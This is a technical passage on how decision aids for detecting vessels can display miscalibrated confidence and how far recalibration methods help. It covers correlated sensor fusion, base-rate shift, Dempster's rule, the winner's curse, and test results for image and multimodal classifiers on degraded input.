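Aids that estimate a position face the same problem. For one coordinate, two independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ combine into an estimate with variance P, where

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Engineers call 1/P the information in an estimate with variance P. When two independent estimates are combined, their information adds, so two estimates of variance 4 give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the fused variance is 2. If the second estimate only repeats the first, the variance should stay at 4. An aid that still reports 2 will have squared errors averaging twice the stated variance, which the normalised error test can detect.

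Often the two estimates share only part of their information. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) splits each estimate's information into its own part and a shared part, and shows that simple addition counts the shared part twice. Suppose each estimate's information of 1/4 consists of 1/8 of its own and 1/8 that both share. Counting the shared part once gives a total of 3/8 and a variance of 2.67, whereas simple addition gives 4/8 and a variance of 2.

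Forsling and colleagues identify three causes of correlated errors. Two trackers may use the same data, because they read the same sensor or exchange estimates. Their sensors may interfere with each other. And even trackers that never communicate must predict how the ship will move between readings, so an unexpected turn makes both predictions wrong in the same direction.

Exchanging estimates is especially risky because data can return to their source. Suppose stations A and B each have an independent estimate of a ship's position with variance 4.

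1. A sends its estimate to B. B combines the two and correctly states a variance of 2.
2. B sends the result back to A. A treats it as new evidence and combines it with its own estimate, for a stated variance of 1 / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1.33.
3. A sends that result to B, which combines it with its own and states 1 / (1/2 + 3/4) = 0.8.

Neither station has taken a new reading, so no estimate can have a variance below 2. The true variance of B's final estimate is 2.08, which is 2.6 times the variance B reports. Each further exchange lowers the reported variance.

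A network can also duplicate data without sending them back to their source. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, describes a network in which one sensor's data reach the top station by two routes, making the station overconfident or biased towards that sensor. The duplicates are hard to trace afterwards. Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck note in *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations* that loops can prevent a network from separating common data from independent information.

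Overconfidence can make the estimate itself less accurate, as well as distorting the displayed uncertainty. In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck both track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. Combining the estimates by simple addition works fairly well at first. But as the vehicles keep counting the same data, the calculated uncertainty becomes so small that new readings get too little weight, and when the van turns, the estimated track overshoots the turn. This was a single run, although Forsling and colleagues consider it typical.

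### Covariance intersection and its price

Covariance intersection avoids double counting without requiring anyone to know the correlation. Clark and Campbell, in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters*, credit the method to Julier and Uhlmann. For one coordinate it replaces the sum with a weighted average:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The aid sets the weight ω, which lies between 0 and 1, to minimize the fused variance. Because the two weights add up to 1, any shared information enters exactly once. In the example above, the shared part contributes ω × 1/8 + (1 − ω) × 1/8 = 1/8.

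Under this rule, combining two estimates that each have variance 4 gives a variance of 4, whatever the weight. With variances of 1 and 4, the best choice is ω = 1, which keeps the first estimate and ignores the second, for a variance of 1. If the two estimates were independent, correct fusion would have reduced the variance to 0.8.

Covariance intersection helps more when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, compared with 9 in each sensor's weak direction. If the sensors' errors were independent, a variance of 0.9 would be justified, so 1.8 would be twice as large as necessary.

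The method guarantees that the stated variance is never too small, whatever the correlation, provided that the original estimates don't understate their variances. It therefore cannot correct for an overconfident sensor. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no better bound exists for two estimates when the correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a better bound may exist.

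Covariance intersection produces underconfidence when inputs are independent. Clark and Campbell describe an extension to other probability distributions, a weighted geometric mean. Applied to the ten vessel reports, it gives 2%, which is right if they are ten copies of one report but far too low if they are independent, when the correct figure is 91%. In the independent case, an analyst with a threshold of 20% would drop a flag that is very probably real. Designers do better to keep the inputs close to independent where they can. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, suggests that stations exchange the differences between their readings and their predictions, rather than complete estimates, and use covariance intersection when that is not enough.

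### A changed base rate

Even when the inputs are independent, combining them gives the wrong probability if the prior is wrong. A trained model's confidence figures reflect the base rate in its training data, so they are miscalibrated when the model is used where the base rate is different.

Suppose an aid detects 90% of real vessels and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty images. If 10% of images contain a vessel, 10,000 images produce 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones, so 67% of alerts are correct. If only 0.1% contain a vessel, the same number of images produces nine correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so less than 2% of alerts are correct, even though the aid detects vessels as well as before. An organisation can cause this drop just by giving the aid more to search. For example, if developers build an aid on images of known smuggling routes and the coastguard then applies it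 to the whole ocean, most of the added images will be empty.

When only the base rate has changed, the repair is a constant shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

corrected log-odds = displayed log-odds + ln(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

Here π₀ is the base rate in training and π₁ the base rate in use. In the example, the displayed odds are 2 (a confidence of 67%). Moving from a base rate of 10% to 0.1% divides the odds by 111, so the corrected odds are 0.018, a confidence of 1.8%.

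Developers sometimes create the mismatch deliberately. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that many medical models learn from data in which sick and healthy patients are more evenly balanced than in practice. If half the training cases have a disease that affects 1% of patients in use, the odds implied by every displayed probability are 99 times too high. A displayed 50% should be 1%, a displayed 90% should be 8%, and a displayed 99.9% should be 91%. The error ranges from 9 to 82 percentage points in these three cases, so an operator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

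The correction assumes that vessels and empty sea each look the same as they did in training, but winter cloud changes how they look. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial check based on the AUROC, the measure of discrimination, which stays the same when only the base rate changes. If the AUROC has moved by more than sampling error, something else has changed too. An unchanged AUROC does not prove that the base rate is the only difference.

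Developers also need to know the new base rate. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates it from pilot cases with known outcomes and chooses the shift that makes the average corrected confidence equal the observed rate. When events are rare, a precise estimate requires a large pilot. With ten vessels in 10,000 images, the estimated rate has a standard error of about a third of its value. Even a rough estimate removes most of the error, however. If the estimate is a third too high, the aid displays 2.3% instead of the correct 1.8%, compared with 67% before correction.

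The new rate can also be estimated from the model's outputs on cases without known outcomes, though this works less well when the model is badly calibrated to begin with. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the estimates worsened as calibration did, but they remained far closer to the true rate than the uncorrected rate was.

### Dempster's rule and conflicting sources

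Sources may disagree because one has failed, and a display that combines them should then show less confidence. Some aids combine sources with Dempster's rule, from the theory of evidence that Dempster began in 1967 and Shafer formalised in 1976. Each source assigns a belief value to each possible class and an uncommitted remainder u to lack of evidence, and these values sum to 1. For example, a radar might assign 0.8 to "vessel" and leave 0.2 uncommitted.

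Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, use a simplified form of the rule to combine the outputs of neural networks. If two sources have beliefs b₁ and b₂ in a class, the fused belief and the fused uncertainty are

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (1 − C)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

C measures the conflict between the two sources. It is the sum, over all pairs of different classes, of the first source's belief in one class multiplied by the second source's belief in the other. The rule discards this conflicting share and divides the rest by 1 − C so that it sums to 1 again.

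Suppose the radar assigns 0.8 to "vessel" and a camera assigns 0.8 to "empty sea", each with 0.2 uncommitted. The conflict between them is C = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the combined uncertainty is u = 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11. The stated uncertainty has fallen from 0.20 to 0.11 even though the two sources contradict each other.

In general, the rule never gives a combined uncertainty larger than the smaller of u₁ and u₂. Multiplying out the beliefs shows that 1 − C equals u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ plus the sum of the products b₁b₂, which cannot be negative. So 1 − C is at least as large as both u₁ and u₂, and dividing u₁u₂ by it gives a result no larger than either. Han and colleagues prove that adding a source never raises the uncertainty, and they present this as an advantage. They also state that conflict raises u, but this is correct only in comparison with less conflict. If the radar and the camera had agreed,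 u would have been 0.04.

How much this misleads an operator depends on which number the aid displays. In the example, the fused beliefs in "vessel" and "empty sea" are both 0.44. The method of Han and colleagues shares the remaining 0.11 equally between them, giving each class a probability of 50%, which is sensible when the evidence is evenly contradictory. But an operator who sees "uncertainty 11%" would conclude that the aid has good evidence. Designers can avoid this by also displaying the conflict, C, because a value of 0.64 is a sign that one of the sources may be faulty.

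With three classes, the class probabilities can go wrong too. Suppose one source gives 0.99 to "trawler" and 0.01 to "cargo ship", and another gives 0.99 to "tanker" and 0.01 to "cargo ship", with nothing uncommitted. The cargo ship is the only class to which both sources give any belief, so the rule assigns it 100%. If each source instead leaves 0.01 uncommitted and lowers its main belief to 0.98, trawler and tanker receive 0.49 each and the cargo ship 0.015. The uncommitted belief falls to 0.005, half its value in either source. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, a 2026 paper, notes that such counterintuitive results have led to many alternative rules.

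Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are distinct and reliable, as *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) points out. If the sources are not distinct, the rule counts the same evidence more than once. For example, if a report gives 0.2 to "vessel" and leaves 0.8 uncommitted, combining ten copies of it shrinks the uncertainty to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, and raises belief in a vessel to 0.89, although the only evidence is one weak report. Recent designs still use the rule. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) prefers it because it penalises conflict, and describes the uncertainty as falling exponentially with the number of informative inputs.

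### Showing only the highest scores

Overloaded operators often see only the top of a ranked list. This does no harm if the confidence figures are calibrated, because hiding the flags marked 10% does not change how many of those marked 90% are right.

When confidence figures are noisy, a case can reach the top of the list because of a real signal or because an error raised its figure. Suppose 900 images each have a 30% chance of containing a vessel, and noise makes the aid display 10% on a third of them, 30% on another third and 50% on the rest. The average displayed confidence over all 900 images is 30%, which matches the true chance. But an analyst who sees only the top 300 sees 50% on every image, so the aid is overconfident by 20 points on those images.

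Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, treat it both for a single winner and for the top few candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the highest score overstates the truth on average, when errors are normally distributed and average zero:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

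Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the mean on average, and it grows with the number of cases, from 1.54 for ten to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

To see the effect on a display, suppose the scores are log-odds with a mean of −2 (a confidence of 12%) and a standard deviation of 1, and half their variance is noise. For each queue size, the table shows a case whose score equals the average highest score in a queue of that size.

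| Cases in the queue | Displayed confidence of the top case | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 24% |
| 100 | 62% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 41% |

The gap grows from 15 points to 37 as the queue gets longer, although the aid and its noise stay the same. Recalibration can fix this. In the example, half the variance is noise, so developers would move every score halfway towards the mean, and the top figures would then be right on average.

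A single correction fails when some cases are much noisier than others, as they are with degraded inputs. Suppose an aid scores 10,000 images and displays 95%, its highest figure, on 200 of them. For 100 of these the figure is correct, and 95 contain vessels. The other 100 come from a faulty sensor and show only empty sea. Only 47.5% of the 200 top-ranked images therefore contain vessels, but if all the other figures are calibrated, the ECE is still only 0.0095. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case in treatment selection. The model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but its top-ranked treatment lies where data are sparse and delivers none of the predicted benefit.

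An aid can become overconfident when it selects among several sensors' outputs for the same case. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of vessels and gives false alarms on 5% of empty images, and 10% of images contain a vessel. Its alerts are right 67% of the time. If a station installs ten such sensors with independent errors, and the aid raises an alert whenever any of them does, it misses almost no vessels. But it gives a false alarm on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of empty images, and only 22% of its alerts are right. If the screen still shows the 67% that was correct for one sensor, it overstates confidence by 45 percentage points.

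### What the formulas cannot supply

These calculations don't show how large the errors are in a real aid. Estimating that requires the correlation between sensor errors in fog, this month's base rate, the frequency of conflict between sources, and the share of noise in the scores. Designers rarely know these values, and small differences in them can change the result substantially. In the ten-report example, lowering the correlation from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the correct probability from 28% to 55%.

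The formulas also describe fixed rules, whereas many aids learn from data how to combine their inputs. A trained fusion model can learn that two sensors usually fail together and give their agreement less weight. Its confidence may then be calibrated as long as the sensors behave as they did in training. Tests on the model itself would be needed to show whether it stays calibrated when a sensor fails.

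## Tests of image classifiers on degraded input

Researchers test how a model handles degraded input by training it on clean images, damaging the test images in graded steps, and recording its accuracy and confidence at each step. The labels stay the same, since a photograph of a ship still shows a ship with fog added, so the researchers, unlike the coastguard station, know the correct answer for every image. They also know that the damage caused any change in accuracy or confidence.

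Accuracy will fall as the images get worse. The question is whether confidence falls with it or more slowly.

### Older and newer models

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can be overconfident even on clean images. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, and larger networks have more capacity to do so. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, recalibration and test images all came from the same distribution.

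Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on corrupted versions of two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They used 16 kinds of corruption at five levels each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption grew, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones.

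Some newer models are underconfident on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three current-generation image models with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right on 86.2% of clean images but underconfident, with an ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, ECE rose with each level of severity for the older models and fell for the newer ones.

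The newer models improved partly because they started out underconfident on clean images. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, though less in the newer one. Suppose a model is right on 86% of clean images and displays an average confidence of 77%. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 73%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy fell more than confidence. With enough further corruption, such a model would become overconfident too.

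The advantage also disappeared on specialist images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including the newer ones. They suggest, but did not test, that the good results on ImageNet come from extensive pre-training on similar photographs. Many decision aids work with specialist images, so the skin results are probably the better guide.

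### Sixteen encoders for satellite images

The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues is the closest to the coastguard case. It tests 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Developers train an encoder once on a large collection of images, then fit a small classifier on top of it for each task. Eight of the encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline.

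Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and fitted the classifiers to clean images from four datasets of 10 to 45 classes each. They then corrupted the test images in three ways. Simulated cloud and its shadow covered about a fifth of the image at level 1 and all of it at level 5. Simulated detector noise increased at each level, and motion blur smeared the image over 3 to 21 pixels. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

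| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, level 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, level 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, level 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, level 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Nearly every encoder became overconfident. At the worst cloud level, expected calibration error averaged about 0.50 across all 16 encoders, so a display would have shown average confidence of up to 65% for answers that were right 15% of the time. If cloud hid everything in the image, no model could be accurate, but the models' confidence should have dropped too.

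In two of the datasets, some encoders used infrared and other bands as well as colour, which might account for part of the difference between the groups. The other two datasets contain only colour images, so every encoder received the same input. On these, the satellite-trained and general encoders had almost the same ECE on clean images (0.023 and 0.024), so a buyer who compared them only on clean images would have missed the gap at cloud level 3, where ECE was 0.44 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.25 for the general ones.

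Tests on clean images were also of little use for identifying which individual encoders would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again at cloud level 3. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. Swin-Tiny, a general encoder, had the worst ECE on clean images (0.064) and the best at cloud level 3 (0.09).

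One possible cause is that the satellite-trained encoders' output changes too little when an image is damaged. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their outputs for clean and corrupted images scored about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the general encoders. If cloud barely changes the encoder's output, the classifier that uses it receives little information that could lower its confidence. This evidence is only correlational, and Panopticon is a clear exception. This satellite-trained encoder scored 0.79 but made the fewest highly confident errors. The two groups also differ in size, architecture and training method, and the pre-training of many general encoders included blurred and recoloured images.

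### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple and widely used form of recalibration. A classifier gives each class a raw score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

confidence in class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all classes, and an uncorrected model has a temperature T of 1. Developers then make the correction in three steps:

1. They set aside labelled images that the model did not train on. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 clean images per dataset.
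2. They find the value of T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on those images.
3. They use that T for every later image.

With raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the model displays 84% for the first class. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 63%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 98%. The highest score stays the highest, so the answer never changes.

This works well on images like the ones the developers set aside. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean ImageNet photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But at cloud level 3, the satellite-trained encoders' ECE barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.403, and the general encoders' ECE rose from 0.241 to 0.251.

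The correction fails to transfer because clean images do not show how much cloud will reduce accuracy. Suppose the classifier gives clean images scores of 3, 1 and 0 and is right 80% of the time, so that a temperature of 1.15 produces the correct confidence. If it is right only 40% of the time on cloudy images with the same scores, the correct temperature is about 8.6. The developers cannot learn that value without labelled cloudy images, and they would need a separate correction for each condition, as in the earlier fog example.

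Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. If a model is underconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises all its confidence figures. This removes the underconfidence that would have offset some of the overconfidence under corruption. This happened with EVA, a newer model, in tests by Hekler and colleagues, where temperature scaling raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 at corruption level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. Temperature scaling also raised Swin-Tiny's ECE at cloud level 3 by 0.069, nearly doubling it.

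*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger failure of temperature scaling, which raised a conventionally trained network's ECE from 0.258 to 0.362 on corrupted images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In the same paper, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.419 to 0.057 on a satellite dataset with real differences between regions. A single temperature can work on new images when they need about the same correction as the images the developers used to fit it.

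### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The aid displays the average of the networks' probabilities. The networks mostly agree on familiar images, so the average stays high, but they may make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones, which lowers it.

Suppose five networks each choose between "trawler" and "cargo ship" with 90% confidence. If all five choose "trawler", the aid displays 90%. If three choose "trawler" and two choose "cargo ship", it displays the average for "trawler", which is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58, or 58%. The display warns the operator only if the networks disagree, so it still shows 90% if cloud misleads all five in the same way.

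In the image tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE under heavier corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not give the same benefit, so the gain did not come from size alone.

Ensembles helped much less on satellite images. At cloud level 3, ensembles of five lowered ECE by an average of 0.024, from about 0.33. At level 5, they improved calibration considerably for some encoders but worsened it for six of the 15. The benefit was probably smaller partly because Lehmann and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of one fixed encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks separately. If the encoder's output hardly responds to cloud, all five classifiers receive the same misleading numbers.

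Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty about the classification rule itself. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. For an operator who mostly sees clear images, the change would usually make the confidence display less well calibrated.

### Conformal prediction

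Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of classes and promises that the list will contain the true class at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use a coverage of 80%. With 99 labelled images set aside, the method works as follows:

1. For each image, compute how badly the true class fits. Siahkali and colleagues take the best raw score among the other classes and subtract the true class's raw score.
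2. Sort the 99 results from best fit to worst and take the 80th as the threshold. In general, for n images, it is the result at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new image, compute the same quantity for every class and list each class that fits at least as well as the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order of fit. It therefore falls within the first 80 places, and so appears in the list, 80% of the time. This guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence or even an accurate model, because a poor model produces longer lists. But it holds only on average over images from that source, so it doesn't cover cloudy images if the 99 were clear.

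Siahkali and colleagues altered the appearance of CIFAR-10 images and added noise of increasing strength. The table shows the results. Noise makes the true class fit worse while the threshold stays the same, and the adjusted threshold is their proposed fix.

| Noise strength | Coverage with clean-image threshold | Classes listed | Coverage with adjusted threshold | Classes listed | Classes needed for 80% coverage |
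|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 90% | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 91% | 3.84 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 78% | 4.84 | 5.06 |

At the highest noise level, coverage with the clean-image threshold fell to 30%, so an operator who relied on the stated 80% would have been wrong about most images. The lists did not get longer, so the operator could not have detected the drop from their length. The average length can be below one because some lists are empty.

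The repair uses unlabelled images from the noisy source. It treats a class as the true one if the model's probabilities are concentrated on it, and picks a class at random if they are spread out. Random classes usually fit badly, so they raise the threshold and lengthen the lists. This restored much of the coverage but can make the lists longer than necessary. On lightly corrupted images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method listed 15 classes on average when about six would have been enough for 80% coverage. On handwritten digits under the strongest noise, coverage still reached only 53%.

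### Abstaining when confidence is low

An aid can also withhold its least confident answers and pass those images to a person. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction. One version withholds every answer below a fixed threshold, such as 60% confidence. This rule depends on how high the confidence figures are, so it would let many wrong answers through under the heaviest simulated cloud, where average confidence may be as high as 65% but accuracy is 15%.

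The other version withholds a fixed share of outputs, so it needs only discrimination. Lehmann and colleagues withheld the least confident 10% and compared the accuracy of the remaining 90% with that of all outputs. As corruption grew, the gain in accuracy fell to about zero, and for a few encoders withholding slightly lowered accuracy.

This test is not very informative when accuracy is very low. If only 15% of answers are right, an aid that withheld 10% of its answers, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy only to 17% (0.15 / 0.90). A second measure avoids this problem. It compares the error rate of the accepted answers with the rate under a perfect ordering, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and averages the difference over every possible share of answers accepted. This excess error was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 at cloud level 3 and 0.201 at level 5. Both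 the order of the confidence figures and their level had therefore become much less useful.

Abstention based on confidence fails when wrong answers carry high confidence, because the aid keeps those answers. Across 15 encoders, 9.9% of the corrupted test images received a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and also had an encoder output unusually far from that of the clean image. The share was 14% for satellite-trained encoders and 6% for general ones. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on changes in the encoder's output instead, but it is not known whether this would improve calibration.

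Even with a perfect confidence signal, abstention moves work to the operator. An aid that is right on 15% of cloudy images should withhold its answers on most of them, which leaves those images to an analyst who may have time to examine only 100 of 600 files.

### Methods that report gains under corruption

Some recent methods do much better than ordinary temperature scaling without using corrupted images to fit the correction. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, let the temperature depend on how an image's confidence ranks among the clean images set aside for recalibration:

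T = a × (1 − q) + b

Here q is the share of those clean images whose confidence is no higher than the new image's. The developers fit a and b to the clean images. An image with very low confidence gets a temperature close to a + b, and one with very high confidence gets a temperature close to b. When corruption lowers an image's confidence, q falls, so the correction grows automatically.

In a test on CIFAR-100 at the highest level of corruption, a transformer model had an ECE of 0.330 without correction, 0.293 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.099 with the new method. The method assumes that corruption roughly preserves the order of the confidence figures. If cloud leaves an image's confidence unchanged, q and T don't change either, and the cloudy image gets the same correction as a clear one. The method would therefore do little to correct the highly confident errors of the satellite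 encoders.

Zhang and colleagues instead remove fine detail from some of the training images, because corruption mostly alters fine detail and a model that depends on that detail can become confidently wrong. This can make the model underconfident on clean images, so the method also adjusts any training step that would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average expected calibration error was 0.090, compared with 0.235 after conventional training, at about the same accuracy. On tissue images from a different hospital, it was 0.024 instead of 0.122.

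### Simulated and real damage

A method that improves calibration on simulated damage may not do so on real changes in the input. AugMix, an older method that trains a network on artificially distorted images, reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.235 to 0.110. On the tissue images from another hospital, it raised ECE from 0.122 to 0.170 and reduced accuracy from 87% to 71%. The distortions used in training resembled the simulated corruption but not the differences between hospitals.

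The severity levels are also hard to translate into operating conditions. Lehmann and colleagues tuned the cloud density separately for each dataset, so level 3 is not the same physical cloud in all of them. They cite a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and time on which satellite models lost roughly 15 to 20% of their accuracy, far less than under the heavier simulated cloud. The ECE of 0.40 at cloud level 3 is therefore not an estimate of the calibration error in an ordinary winter month. To estimate that, a station would need labelled images from its own winters.

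These tests involve no operators, so they measure the displayed confidence but not its effect on decisions. An analyst who has time to open a cloudy image can see the cloud and may discount a confidence of 65%.

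## Tests of fusion models with corrupted, missing or conflicting sensors

When cloud hides an image, a fusion model can still use its other inputs, unlike a classifier that relies on the image alone. The fusion model may therefore lose little accuracy, and its confidence should fall only as far as its accuracy does. Researchers test this by removing an input, adding noise to it, or replacing it with one from a different case.

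### Confidence that rises when an input is lost

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, proposed that a model's confidence should never rise when it loses an input, and measured how often existing models break this principle. For each test case, they recorded the model's confidence with all inputs present, then removed inputs one at a time in random order until one was left, recording the confidence after each removal. The violation rate is the share of removals after which confidence rose.

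Ma and colleagues tested three models. CPM-Nets classifies a case from whatever inputs are available, and MIWAE first reconstructs the missing ones. MMTM, which combines colour and depth images, needs both, so they replaced one with strong noise instead of removing it. The table shows some of the results, with and without a training penalty they designed to reduce violations.

| Model | Data | Violation rate | Violation rate with penalty |
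|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Nets | Birds (photographs and text) | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| CPM-Nets | Malware | 23% | 13% |
| CPM-Nets | Faces | 39% | 15% |
| MIWAE | Malware | 39% | 8% |
| MIWAE | Handwritten digits | 34% | 30% |
| MMTM | Scenes (NYUD2) | 58% | 47% |
| MMTM | Scenes (SUN RGB-D) | 57% | 53% |

A likely cause is that a network learns to depend too heavily on one input. Across training runs of MMTM, the violation rate had a correlation above 0.9 with a measure of this dependence. The dominant input differed from case to case, so giving the same input less weight in every case would not solve the problem.

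The penalty acts during training:

penalty = max(0, confidence with fewer inputs − confidence with more inputs)

If a model's confidence is 80% from radar alone and 69% from radar and camera together, the penalty is 0.11. If the figures are the other way round, the penalty is zero. Developers multiply the penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary training loss. Ma and colleagues also tried penalising the difference without the floor at zero, but training then produced extremely low confidence whenever an input was missing. They skip the penalty when the model's answer from all inputs is wrong, so that training does not raise confidence in a wrong answer.

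The penalty lowered the violation rate in all 12 reported combinations of model and dataset. It also improved accuracy in some noisy conditions. With strong noise in the bird photographs, it raised CPM-Nets' accuracy from 71% to 81%, although results varied by several points between runs. With the same noise in the text, the gain was about one point.

These results don't show that confidence became better calibrated, because the violation rate doesn't depend on whether answers are right. On the malware data, for example, the penalty nearly halved CPM-Nets's violation rate, but the model's negative log-likelihood stayed at 0.688, close to the 0.693 that a model would score by always assigning 50% to each of two classes. CPM-Nets was right about 85% of the time, so it was probably severely underconfident both with and without the penalty.

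### Why a correct confidence can rise too

Even for someone who reasons correctly by Bayes' rule, more information reduces uncertainty only on average, so the principle can fail in individual cases.

Suppose half of all images contain a vessel, a radar is right 80% of the time and a camera 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. With the radar alone, the correct confidence is 80%. With the camera added, the two sensors either agree or disagree.

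| Camera's report | Share of cases | More likely answer | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the radar | 74% | The one both give | 97% |
| Contradicts the radar | 26% | The camera's | 69% |

Confidence averages 90% with both sensors and 80% with the radar alone. But in 26% of cases the camera contradicts the radar, and confidence should then fall from 80% to 69%. Removing the camera in those cases raises confidence back to 80%, which counts as a violation, so even a perfectly calibrated model has a violation rate of 26%.

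The general rule is

average of max P(class | x₁, x₂) ≥ max P(class | x₁)

where x₁ is the first input, the average runs over the values that the second input x₂ might take, and the maximum is over classes. It follows because the average of several maxima can never be smaller than the maximum of the averages. Ma and colleagues defend their principle with mutual information, which measures how much an input reduces uncertainty on average. That supports the average version of the principle but not the version for every case.

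The penalty can therefore push a good model away from the correct confidence figures. To avoid the penalty entirely in the radar example, the model would have to display at least 80% when the sensors contradict each other, where 69% is correct, or at most 69% for the radar alone, where 80% is correct. Applying the penalty only to correct answers does not solve this, because the camera's answer is correct in 69% of the contradictory cases.

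The penalty may still help a model that depends too heavily on one input. But developers should choose its strength by checking calibration separately for each set of available inputs, rather than by driving the violation rate towards zero. The rate also means little unless we know how often the sensors should disagree. Even a correct reasoner could have MMTM's 58% rate, since many small drops in confidence can accompany a few large gains.

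### Averaging the evidence from conflicting sensors

Dempster's rule can lower the stated uncertainty even when two sources contradict each other. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, designed an alternative for such cases. In their method, a separate network for each source produces an amount of evidence e for each class, which is zero or more. With K classes,

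S = Σ (e_k + 1), belief in class k = e_k / S, uncertainty u = K / S

More evidence therefore means less uncertainty. To combine sources, the method averages their evidence for each class.

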